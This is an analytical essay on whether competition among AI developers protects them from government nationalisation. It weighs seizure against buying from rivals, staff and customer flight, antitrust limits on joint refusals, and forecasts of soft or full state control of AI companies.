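# Does competition between AI developers protect them from government takeover?

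## What a government takeover of an AI developer could mean

A small number of private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and governments depend on those systems more each year. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that about 1.7 million of its 3.5 million staff were using AI by November 2026, up from 80,000 a year earlier (Infobae, *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios*, 2026). Governments also fear these systems, because a model that helps defenders find software flaws can help attackers find them too. This dependence and fear have led people to ask whether a state might one day take over an AI company.

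Suppose a government wants to use a company's AI and the company refuses, but four other companies sell nearly the same thing. Some people think these competitors make a takeover much less likely, because the government can buy from them instead. Others think a state that badly wants control of a technology will take it however many firms sell it, or that having several firms hold a dangerous technology is itself a reason for the state to step in.

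In 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use, the Pentagon gave the developer Anthropic a supply-chain-risk designation, a US finding that bars a supplier's products from certain government systems and contracts. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to review it. Rival suppliers were available throughout. Yet senior officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, argued that patching weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without Anthropic's Mythos model, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The NSA kept using the model. Competition may therefore protect a developer less when its rivals' models are only nearly as good.

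### The developers, and how several could become one

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini; Meta; and SpaceX, whose xAI business makes Grok. These five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia met Trump administration officials on 3 December 2026 to discuss a voluntary safety accord, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). China's strong developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run the model. No government can recall such a model once people have copied it.

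In a multipolar scenario, several independent developers hold AI of similar ability, so none of them can dictate terms alone. The present looks like this, though how closely depends on measurements of the gap between developers. In a single-developer scenario, one developer holds the most advanced AI. This could happen in two ways, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a version of each to his staff in October 2026, according to The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*.

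One way is for a developer to gain a runaway lead. In Altman's version, a developer builds AI that can improve itself, gains overwhelming economic power from it, and uses that power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. Altman called this outcome terrible. A lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals, including states, is a decisive strategic advantage.

The other way is a merger, in which the leading laboratories would combine or pass their research through a single international consortium. The consortium would be modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and would supply models to the participating countries. Altman credited this idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but Altman himself preferred an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would leave the developers separate. A merger creates a centralised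 project if a government leads or approves it and the merged effort replaces the competing developers.

Each route gives a different reason to doubt that competition protects developers from takeover. If one developer gains a runaway lead, its rivals can no longer compete with it, so it loses whatever protection they gave it just when it is most worth taking over. If the state orders developers to merge, it does so despite the competition between them.

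### The steps of control

Kalash argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026) that a sudden government takeover is unlikely in most democracies, and that nationalisation tends to begin with measures such as equity stakes, procurement and export controls. He concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already started. That is a rather broad use of the word, which is more useful when reserved for cases where the state takes ownership of a company or an industry. "Soft nationalisation" then means the growth of state control over what private developers build, release and sell, without a transfer of ownership. The steps between ordinary regulation and state ownership are roughly as follows.

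The mildest form of government involvement is reporting and testing. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prioritise government orders and direct supplies for national defence, to make developers of powerful models share their safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. The Trump administration's executive order of 2 June 2026 instead offers developers a voluntary 30-day channel for giving the government access to a model before release, and the NSA runs the tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Officials learn what a model can do, but the company still decides what happens to it.

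Conditions on release take part of that decision away. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals in or outside the country, including the company's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor, as Aydoğan Ağlarcı reported in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The restriction was temporary, but the threat of another is real. Emil Michael has since called export controls a proper tool against developers that do not cooperate, Stan reported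 in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026).

The next step is priority access and classified work, where the state may put its orders ahead of other customers', direct computing capacity, or have models adapted inside secure facilities. Anthropic has placed engineers within the NSA. OpenAI works for the Pentagon under contracts that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, so a developer can do some classified work and still keep terms of its own. It is unclear how long it could keep them once the military depended on its product.

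A minority shareholding makes the state a part-owner. The federal government has taken stakes in 41 companies during Donald Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest is about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, for up to $8.9 billion. None of the examples CBS News lists is a frontier developer, but Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

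Seizure means the state compels a company to give up operating control, whether or not the state also takes lasting ownership. No government has done this to a frontier AI developer. The best-known American case is from April 1952, when President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to run most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The owners kept title to the mills, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman within two months.

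The most extreme form of takeover is full state ownership. On 1 January 1947, for example, the British state became the owner of the country's coal mines, and the National Coal Board replaced hundreds of private companies.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in June 2026, gives a staged version of this path for the United States. It begins with visibility (reporting, evaluations, disclosure of computing clusters) and moves to conditional permission, under which the government has a say over certain training runs and deployments. Operational integration follows, with classified development and priority access to chips and power. Hard nationalisation becomes a serious option only after these have failed to satisfy the government, or after a crisis. Four kinds of event could speed things up:

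- a model that crosses a recognised threshold of danger, especially if its own developer admits that general release is unsafe;
- a major training run or jump in ability that officials learn about too late;
- military dependence on frontier models;
- a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

This forecast rests on argument, and nobody can yet check most of it. Its claim that Washington will prefer indirect control for as long as it can fits what the government has done so far, but the idea of an orderly progression fits less well. In the executive order of 2 June, the administration rejected any system of licences for frontier models, and ten days later it used export law to take one off the market. Shareholdings are also hard to place in the progression, since a government can buy shares without going through any of the earlier stages, and those shares may give it little say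 in the company.

### Why ownership and control come apart

The federal government owned no part of Anthropic when it forced the suspension of Fable 5. It owns about a tenth of Intel, but that stake alone does not let it decide which chips Intel may sell. At US Steel it holds a "golden share", which lets it veto some corporate decisions and so gives it control far out of proportion to any money invested. Kalash recommends non-voting shares for AI companies because they would give the public a portion of the profits without giving officials power over the models.

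State ownership can even weaken a government's control over a developer. A state that holds shares in a developer loses money when it fines the developer, breaks it up or keeps its products off the market. Kalash warns that such a state might investigate less aggressively, and notes that a small public stake might appeal to companies as low-cost political protection.

China shows how much control a government can have over AI developers without owning them. The Chinese state can use model registration, security reviews, procurement and the allocation of computing power to make a private laboratory serve national goals, so it has less need to seize one. The Cairo Review calls this state steering and expects the American system to reach something similar by a different route, with developers remaining privately owned but subject to security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority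 in a crisis.

Developers do not always resist state control. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in an essay of 30 November 2026 that the government should have authority to block training or releases, and that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. This authority, if applied by law to every company, would fall far short of seizure but would still greatly increase state control.

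### Would it, could it, should it

People who argue about takeovers often fail to separate three questions: whether a government would want to take over a developer, whether it could, and whether it should.

A government could have two motives for taking over an AI developer. One is access, where the government wants to use the developer's AI on its own terms. This motive is strongest when the developer refuses a use that officials consider essential. The other is denial, where the government wants to stop anyone else from holding or releasing a dangerous capability. This motive can arise even when the developer gives the government everything it asks for.

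The effect of rival developers depends on the government's motive. A government with an access motive has a good outside option, meaning an alternative if negotiations fail, when another company will sell it an equivalent model on acceptable terms. A second supplier does not help a government with a denial motive, and may be another place from which the capability can spread. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what had alarmed the government. If so, the order removed one source of the capability and left others in place.

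Whether a government could take over a developer depends partly on the law and partly on whether the developer would keep working afterwards. A direct takeover in the United States would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional power that courts could not settle quickly. Those questions may not prevent an attempt, since in the steel case Truman acted first and lost in court afterwards. A nationalised laboratory that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power, as The Cairo Review points out about China.

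The most open disagreement is over whether governments should take over AI developers. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted to hold. Adam Thierer opposes state control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describing the demand for it as one of many similar demands that have greeted each major technology. Even if one of them is right about what should happen, that is little evidence of what will happen, because a government may wrongly seize a company or wrongly leave it alone.

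### Taking one company and taking all of them

How much competition protects developers also depends on how many of them the government takes over. If it takes over one, the others can offer jobs to its staff and service to its customers, so the government has to consider whether the company will soon fall behind its rivals. If it takes over every developer in the country, no domestic rivals are left to attract those people, and only foreign developers and open-weight models remain outside its control.

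Milder steps of control can also target one company or all of them. The June order applied only to Anthropic, while Altman has suggested that all the leading AI companies should give the US government 5% of their equity, as Moon reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). A company that alone faces a demand can suggest that the government turn to a competitor instead, or warn that it will fall behind its competitors. These replies are of little use when every competitor faces the same demand.

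Taking over every AI developer would be harder than taking over one, because the government would have to separate Google's and Meta's AI work from the rest of two very large businesses, or take those businesses too, and deal with several sets of shareholders at once. So a crowded field might make it less necessary to take over any one developer and harder to take over them all. But which developers a government would target also depends on its motive. A government that wants access to the capability can stop once it has one willing supplier, while one that wants to deny it to others has reason to continue until nobody outside its control has it.

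## The case that competition between developers protects them

A buyer that can get what it wants from a willing seller has little reason to take over an unwilling one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied this reasoning to AI developers in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* in March 2026. He was writing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Patel was replying in part to the writer Ben Thompson, who had imagined a private company that developed nuclear weapons and then tried to dictate terms to the American military. Thompson thought the United States would have a clear incentive to destroy such a company.

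Patel agrees that no government would tolerate this from the only company able to build such weapons. But he thinks the comparison fails for AI, partly because AI is more like industrialisation than a bomb. Free societies dealt with the dangers of industrialisation by restricting particular weapons, and left most factories in private hands. He also points to competition, writing that the government's claim that it must override one company's property rights is "extremely weak" if it can sign a voluntary contract with one of Anthropic's half a dozen competitors.

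Patel spends only a few paragraphs on this, and nobody seems to have set out the argument in full. Adam Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute connects the same two subjects in the opposite direction: he argues that nationalisation would destroy competition, which leaves open whether competition prevents nationalisation. The version below is therefore a reconstruction, in three steps:

- A government that can buy from a willing rival gains little by seizing the developer that refuses.
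- The staff and customers of a seized developer can leave for its rivals, so the government ends up with less than it took.
- While several developers stay close together, none of them holds a power that only the state could check.

Most of the reasoning about staff and customers comes from *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by the blogger jhallard, who has a few years of technical experience at a frontier developer. The rest builds on Patel's essay, though the formula that follows appears in neither.

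### Buying from a rival or taking over the leader

Suppose a government has an access motive and no denial motive, which a rival's model could not satisfy. The leading developer refuses its terms and at least one rival accepts them. Four quantities then matter:

- q1 is the value to the government of the leader's model, free of restrictions;
- q2 is the value of the best model that a willing rival will sell;
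- d is the share of q1 that a takeover destroys;
- C is the political, legal and compensation cost of the takeover.

The government does better by taking over the leader than by buying from the rival if

(1 − d) · q1 − C > q2

Suppose, with invented numbers, that q1 = 100, d = 0.2 and C = 10. A takeover gives the government a model worth 80 at a cost of 10, for a net value of 70. If the best willing rival sells a model worth 95, seizing the leader leaves the government 25 worse off than buying from the rival. If the rival's model is worth only 50, seizure leaves the government 20 better off. The formula ignores the price of the rival's contract, and including it would make takeover slightly more attractive. Nobody has measured any of the four quantities.

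Rearranging the condition gives q1 − q2 > d · q1 + C. A takeover is worthwhile only if the leader's advantage over its best willing rival exceeds everything the takeover would waste, which here is 20 + 10 = 30. Close rivals therefore protect the leader only because takeovers are wasteful. If a takeover wasted nothing, even a lead of 100 to 99 would justify one.

C is probably large for today's developers. The Cairo Review points out that they are closely tied into cloud contracts, chip purchases, energy deals and consumer platforms. A commenter on *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, doubts that a government that already had the control it wanted would gain much from owning a developer, given the legal and political overhead.

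The formula omits a third option, which is to accept the leader's restrictions. If the forbidden uses were worth only 4 to the government, a restricted contract would be worth 96, more than the rival's model and much more than a takeover. Dario Amodei made a claim of this kind when he told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that Anthropic's limits had never stopped the Pentagon from doing its work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Hegseth replied that he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions.

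Patel has some sympathy with Hegseth. He imagines Elon Musk offering his Starlink satellite service to a future Democratic administration, but reserving the right to cancel if the military used it in a war that Congress had not authorised. This clause would let a private company shut off a service that soldiers rely on, even though it sounds reasonable. The military would risk losing the service at a bad moment, and that risk becomes more serious as the military grows more dependent on it. Patel says that in Hegseth's place he would probably have refused the contract, but he objects to what the government did after refusing it.

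### The price of being replaceable

The difference q1 − q2 also measures the leader's bargaining power, because it is what the government loses by walking away. So the closeness that protects a developer from seizure also makes it cheap to drop. With the same invented numbers:

| Value of the best willing rival's model (q2) | What the government loses by dropping the leader | What it gains by takeover, compared with buying from the rival |
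|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | −25 |
| 75 | 25 | −5 |
| 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | +20 |

A developer whose rival stands at 95 is safe from seizure but has little bargaining power. If the rival stands at 50, the developer can demand much more, but the government would do better to take it over. The developer has the most bargaining power without risking seizure when its lead is just under 30. Anything that makes takeovers more wasteful, such as staff who would leave or courts that would award high compensation, raises this limit and lets the leader demand more.

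AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* describes the reverse case, in an argument about how to slow AI down. Its hypothetical supply chain has only one company at each level, with one making chips, another collecting data, another training base models, and so on. Any of these companies could hold up development by refusing to continue, because the others would have no competitor to turn to. Competition at each level would remove this power.

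A government that can easily replace a developer also loses little by punishing it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the solution to the disagreement with Anthropic was to cancel its contract, and that going further was a different level of escalation. The formula alone seems to give a government no reason to go further, since punishing a developer doesn't get the government a better model. But q2 is the value of the best rival willing to supply the government, so a government that depends on other suppliers has a reason to punish one developer to discourage the others from refusing.

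Patel accepts that the government has many ways to do this. It controls permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces antitrust law, and holds contracts with the large technology companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. It could make having no dealings with Anthropic an unspoken condition of those contracts. None of these measures requires a seizure, and the presence of rivals does not prevent them.

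He does see one possible limit. As AI becomes part of how companies build and run all their products, a contractor that has to choose between its AI supplier and the Pentagon might give up the Pentagon, which accounts for a tiny share of its revenue. This seems most plausible when the AI supplier has no close rivals. A contractor that could switch from Claude to an equally good model would probably do that and keep its Pentagon business.

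Patel's largest concession is that competition does not protect the limits a developer sets. He expects that many organisations will be able to train models as good as the best of any given date within 12 months, and that one of them will be willing to help with mass surveillance. The task may not need a frontier model. He estimates that processing one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras would cost about $30 billion a year with existing open models, and that the price for a given level of ability falls tenfold each year. For such work, q2 may soon be almost equal to q1 whatever the leading developers decide. Patel concludes that protection has to come from laws and norms against such uses, because a company's refusal only moves the work elsewhere.

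### What a seized developer would lose

The value of d depends on how much of a developer's worth is in things that a state can keep. A state can keep chips and buildings, but according to jhallard, much of the rest is in the heads of researchers, who have no settled recipe and rely on judgement to make expensive bets. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already rich enough to leave on principle. They are also hard to replace, even with a large budget. Meta hired leading researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, and jhallard judges that it still had not caught up.

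He traces this through an imagined confrontation between Anthropic and the government. Officials first compel access to an existing model, which falls behind the frontier within about three months. They then obtain the newest model, but it refuses some military tasks because of its training, so they compel the company to train a version without the refusals. That version is delayed because staff have stopped working late nights and started documenting everything to protect themselves. Three or four senior researchers resign, and their teams have to reorganise.

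Investors then realize that the state might requisition what they have paid for, so the developer's valuation falls. This makes it harder for the developer to pay for chips it has already committed to buy, under contracts worth billions or tens of billions of dollars. The government offers loan guarantees and asks for board seats in return. Security clearances divide the workforce, and business customers leave as their contracts expire. The company is no longer at the frontier by the time the government controls it.

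This is a thought experiment, and each link could be weaker than jhallard supposes. But some historical evidence supports the part about staff. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023. By late Sunday Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had hired him to head its AI research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex-CEO of OpenAI* (2023). By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97%, had threatened to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated Altman and left, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

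The threat was credible because the employees had somewhere else to work. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis. Here's what you need to know* recounts that, according to their letter, Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone at a new subsidiary. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the board members who had removed Altman, signed the letter. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but within three days of doing so it faced losing nearly all of the company's employees. Altman soon returned as chief executive.

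A government would be harder to resist than OpenAI's board was in 2023. The board had no power over Microsoft, while a government could warn rivals against hiring, especially those that want federal contracts. It could also pressure researchers. Many work on visas, and jhallard points out that officials could speed up or slow down renewals to steer them towards favoured companies. It is also unclear how many employees would have left in 2023, since almost none had to carry out their threat to move to Microsoft.

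A milder dispute in 2026 produced a lot of protest but few known resignations. Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused, according to Fortune (2026). When OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon, Fortune named only one person who had left over it, Caitlin Kalinowski, the head of hardware and robotics. A contract is much less provocative than a seizure, so this is weak evidence of how staff would respond to a takeover, but it is a reason not to assume that 97% would leave.

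There is less evidence about customers. *Same Stance, Different Dance*, by the blogger mayaakim, reports that after OpenAI's agreement about 2.5 million people pledged to boycott the company and Anthropic's Claude app reached first place in the United States. But pledging takes little effort, and these consumers were reacting to a voluntary deal rather than a takeover. Their departure would also matter less to a government than to shareholders, because the existing model would remain just as useful to the military. Over time, though, it would reduce the revenue and user data that go into the next model.

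Two considerations suggest that d could be small. First, jhallard thinks his own argument may hold only for a limited time, because every frontier developer is trying to automate its research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one that depends on 15 executives and largely automated research looks more like an ordinary defence contractor, which governments have long experience of managing. A patient government could wait until the staff no longer mattered much and then take control with little loss.

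A government that seized a developer's data centres could hand them to a willing rival instead of running them itself, and jhallard notes that a competing laboratory would immediately know how to use them. In this case competition makes seizure more attractive, because it provides a capable recipient for the assets. The seized developer's know-how would transfer badly, but a government that mainly needed computing power might not care. The seizure would also frighten investors in every other developer, including the rival that received the data centres.

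### Rivals as a check on one another

The last step is that a state has its strongest justification for taking over a private company when that company has become too powerful for anyone else to restrain. Patel agrees that an organisation should not be private if it alone could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and people had reason to fear that its lead would let it take over the world. He says he disagrees with those who want state control mostly because he expects AI to remain multipolar, with many competing companies at each level of the supply chain.

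The whole argument depends on that forecast, because a runaway lead would remove all three protections at once.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, gives a fuller account of how rivals restrain each other. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. With several projects, more people outside each one have the expertise and incentive to expose its malpractice. Each project also has to sell its best systems to keep up, so none can easily reserve them for itself. And because a government has limited attention and only one president, it becomes less closely integrated with each of several projects than it would with a single one.

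Researchers at Forethought conclude that a single AI project would probably be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stress how unsure they are. This concern will influence governments only if officials want checks on power, and some may see independent centres of power as an obstacle.

They do give one reason to think a centralised project is less likely, which is that a government that cares about AI for national security can instead get closely involved through defence contracts and public-private partnerships. They also suggest ways to stop a leader from getting too far ahead, such as requiring it to sell other developers the trained parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best. Such a rule would keep q2 near q1, but it would itself greatly extend state control.

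### When a rival cannot yet do the job

The formula treats models as products that differ only in how good they are. But a rival's model may score as well as the leader's and still be of little immediate use to a government. In February 2026 Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems, and a defence official told Axios that talks with Anthropic continued only because "we need them and we need them now". Hegseth threatened both to drop the company and to use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Making both threats makes some sense for a government that has no replacement ready but expects to have several soon.

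Emil Michael said the discovery of this dependence shocked the Pentagon's leadership (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). He said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" there, while its competitors had been slower to send engineers to work alongside their customers. So q2 depends on security approvals, software connections and trained users as well as on the model, and it can be low even when rivals' scores are close on every public test. It can also rise quickly once a government decides to pay for the work.

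How well a rival can replace the leading developer also varies between tasks. For much military work an older and more reliable model is good enough, as jhallard notes, but in cyberwarfare a small advantage matters a lot. One of the Axios sources thought Claude was ahead in several military applications, including offensive cyber operations. A government might thus face a rival at 95 for paperwork but 50 for hacking, and be tempted to seize the leading developer for its hacking ability alone. Even after the ban, some officials privately wanted Anthropic back for both warfighting and cyber defence, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

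Governments may also want more than one supplier. "I want all of them," Michael said of the developers, because he needed redundancy. If a second working model has value as insurance, taking over the leader can be worthwhile even when the formula shows a loss. In the example, a rival at 75 makes takeover a loss of 5, which an insurance value of 6 would reverse. Additional willing rivals can provide that insurance instead, which is one reason the number of developers matters as well as the quality of the best one.

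### When every rival gives the same answer

Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one will accept the government's terms. If four developers each had an even chance of accepting and decided independently, at least one would accept in 15 cases out of 16. But developers watch each other, hire from the same pool and face the same officials, so their decisions are likely to be similar.

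Competing developers may all accept the government's terms. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed by mid-February 2026 to lift their ordinary safeguards for Pentagon work, and an official claimed that one of them had accepted "all lawful purposes" as the only limit. A developer that holds out is then safe from seizure, but its refusal does little to limit what the government can do.

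The developers may instead all refuse. Altman told his staff that he would draw the same lines as Anthropic, and Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) judged that replacing Claude could become much harder if other leading companies followed. In the formula, a joint refusal lowers q2 to the value of whatever remains, perhaps an open-weight model worth 40, which raises the leader's bargaining power from 5 to 60. But a takeover worth 70 is now better than that model by 30, so the joint refusal also gives the government a reason to seize one of the developers.

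Antitrust law makes such a refusal risky to organise. The U.S. Supreme Court case *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990) involved about 100 private lawyers who handled most of the court-appointed defence of poor people in Washington, DC, for $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983 about 90% of them stopped taking new cases until the city paid more. The city had nobody to replace them, and within ten days officials believed the criminal courts were close to collapse. The city agreed to pay $35 an hour, and the lawyers returned to work about two weeks after they had stopped.

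The joint refusal succeeded, and the Federal Trade Commission brought an antitrust case against the lawyers. The Supreme Court held that competitors who agree to withhold their services to raise the price break antitrust law, even without proof that they had market power. The lawyers argued that better pay would improve the defence of the poor, but the Court held that this did not excuse them.

It is unclear how far this applies to AI developers. The lawyers wanted more money, and the court contrasted them with civil rights campaigners whose boycott it had protected in an earlier case because its aims were political. Developers that jointly refused to support mass surveillance could argue that their aims were closer to the campaigners', but the government could answer that they were protecting themselves from losing business to a less scrupulous rival. Developers that each refused for their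 own reasons would probably be safer, since the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements to restrain trade. But they would have to keep refusing without making any promises to one another, and the government they were refusing would also decide whether to investigate them for colluding.

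## The case that state pressure overrides competition

Patel's argument assumes that a government wants a product and will buy it from whoever sells it. Ben Thompson, whose comparison with nuclear weapons Patel was answering, thinks a government also cares about how much power a private company might gain. Buying a similar model elsewhere does not remove that concern, because the developer that refused to sell still has its own model.

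### Power outside the state

Thompson set out this view in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* (March 2026). He begins with international law, which he calls fake because nobody can enforce it against a powerful state. He sees a company's rights in much the same way. According to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026), he argued in an interview that laws, property rights and corporate independence all ultimately depend on force.

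Dario Amodei had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. Nuclear weapons limit what the United States can do, since it can bomb Iran but not North Korea. He argues that a company with a similar capability would also limit American freedom of action, so the government would care about everything the company was allowed to do, not only the terms on which it served the military.

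Thompson accepts that current models do not rival the American military. But Amodei has argued as loudly as anyone that AI is heading toward that level of power. If Amodei is right, Thompson argues, either Anthropic leaves decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei. Thompson thinks the United States cannot tolerate an "independent power structure" that openly seeks to escape its control.

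He presents this as a description of how states behave, though he also says he would rather see elected officials hold this power than Amodei. He does not endorse the Pentagon's conduct, and he wants Anthropic to survive as an American champion. He advises Anthropic to sell to the government and Congress to pass new laws on digital surveillance. The journalist Nilay Patel called the essay a case for fascism, while Gruber (2026) read it as a case against rule by corporations, but the prediction could be correct on either reading.

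Thompson says little about what happens when several companies hold such power. The economics writer Noah Smith considers that case in the Noahpinion article *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argues that a state must be stronger than any private force on its territory to make and enforce laws. This is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs, or tanks with a working main gun. If one company controlled superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, its chief executive would in effect rule the world. If several companies controlled it, their chief executives would be a small group of "warlords", and the government would be subordinate to all of them. Smith expects any state to try to prevent both outcomes.

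Researchers at Forethought argued that several developers would restrain one another. Smith replies that this restraint does not help a government that none of the developers has to obey. But his reply depends on AI becoming strong enough to defeat an army, which Thompson treats only as a possibility. Thompson also believes that the best defence against AI will be more AI, and that open-source models are therefore safer than a few closed ones. If he is right, having many capable models would leave each company with less independent power, and the state with less reason to break any of them.

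### Two forecasts from 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* (chapter IV, "The Project") that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner expected startling advances by about 2025 or 2026, and expected officials in Washington to become afraid a year later. They might be alarmed by AI that helped novices make biological weapons, or by the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading laboratories. Those laboratories would then merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought this could happen without state ownership, perhaps through a joint venture between cloud companies, laboratories and the government, with ties to the Pentagon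 like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

He also rejected the idea that rival companies could keep such power in check. He wrote that Americans restrain their government's nuclear power through courts, laws and a single chain of command, not by letting many private companies keep arsenals. Like Thompson, he called his main claim descriptive, though he clearly thought the project was necessary.

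*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) found that many of Aschenbrenner's predictions about computing and energy had done well but that most of his political ones had not. Laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coalition. The government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project, and it had loosened export controls on chips, which Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten. An executive order of November 2025 invoked the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, in directing national laboratories to work on AI for science, but it left the AI developers separate. The closest match to the forecast was the growth of defence contracts, including one worth $200 million for Anthropic.

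Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, and he warned that the government would act late and then suddenly. He recalled that in late February 2020 many American officials were still dismissing Covid, and that within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb project also began slowly. Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but the full effort did not start until December 1941. The absence of a project in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence against him than it first appears. But five large American developers would still have to combine within about two years, and none has begun to.

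In 2024, Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, forecast instead that the government would respond to each new security concern with whatever combination of measures seemed sufficient, such as inspectors inside laboratories, approval for large training runs, limits on customers, or board seats. It called this soft nationalisation, and thought the government would turn to full ownership only as a last resort. The industry already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and several of its companies were worth more than $1 trillion each.

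Competition has a limited role in Convergence Analysis's forecast. The group thought officials would hesitate to merge the developers, partly because a merger would remove rivals, incentives and a variety of approaches, but it did not expect this to stop the government from controlling them separately. One reader objected that legal and economic obstacles would seem small to a government alarmed about superintelligence. Events so far fit the group's forecast better than Aschenbrenner's, but it was also much easier to satisfy, because almost any increase in state control would count in its favour.

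### Warnings from inside the industry

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, gave a political reason to expect a takeover. Palantir's software was one way classified users got access to Claude. At a technology summit in early 2026, Karp warned that Silicon Valley would get its own technology nationalised if it planned both to take everyone's white-collar jobs and to refuse to help the military. Elon Musk called this a "good point", according to Futurism.

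Karp's warning concerns the whole industry. A voter who has lost a job to AI may not care which company made the model, so competition does little to protect any developer from that voter's anger. Karp is not neutral, since Palantir benefits when AI companies cooperate with the Pentagon.

Sam Altman was less certain. He said he had long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory". Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported that he was also "terrified" of a world in which AI companies acted as if they had more power than the government. Yet he called the government's treatment of Anthropic an extremely scary precedent.

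These remarks came just after OpenAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon. Altman admitted that the deal was rushed and said he had wanted to calm a dispute that threatened the industry, partly because it raised the prospect of the government nationalising a laboratory, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026). This explanation makes OpenAI look good, and the company also gained a customer from the deal. But if the explanation is even partly true, the possibility of a takeover changed a developer's behaviour without the government taking over any company.

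### A rule can reach every developer

A developer cannot avoid a government demand by referring the government to a competitor when the same law binds them both. If Congress required every developer to get approval before releasing a dangerous model, and there were five developers, the government would supervise all five.

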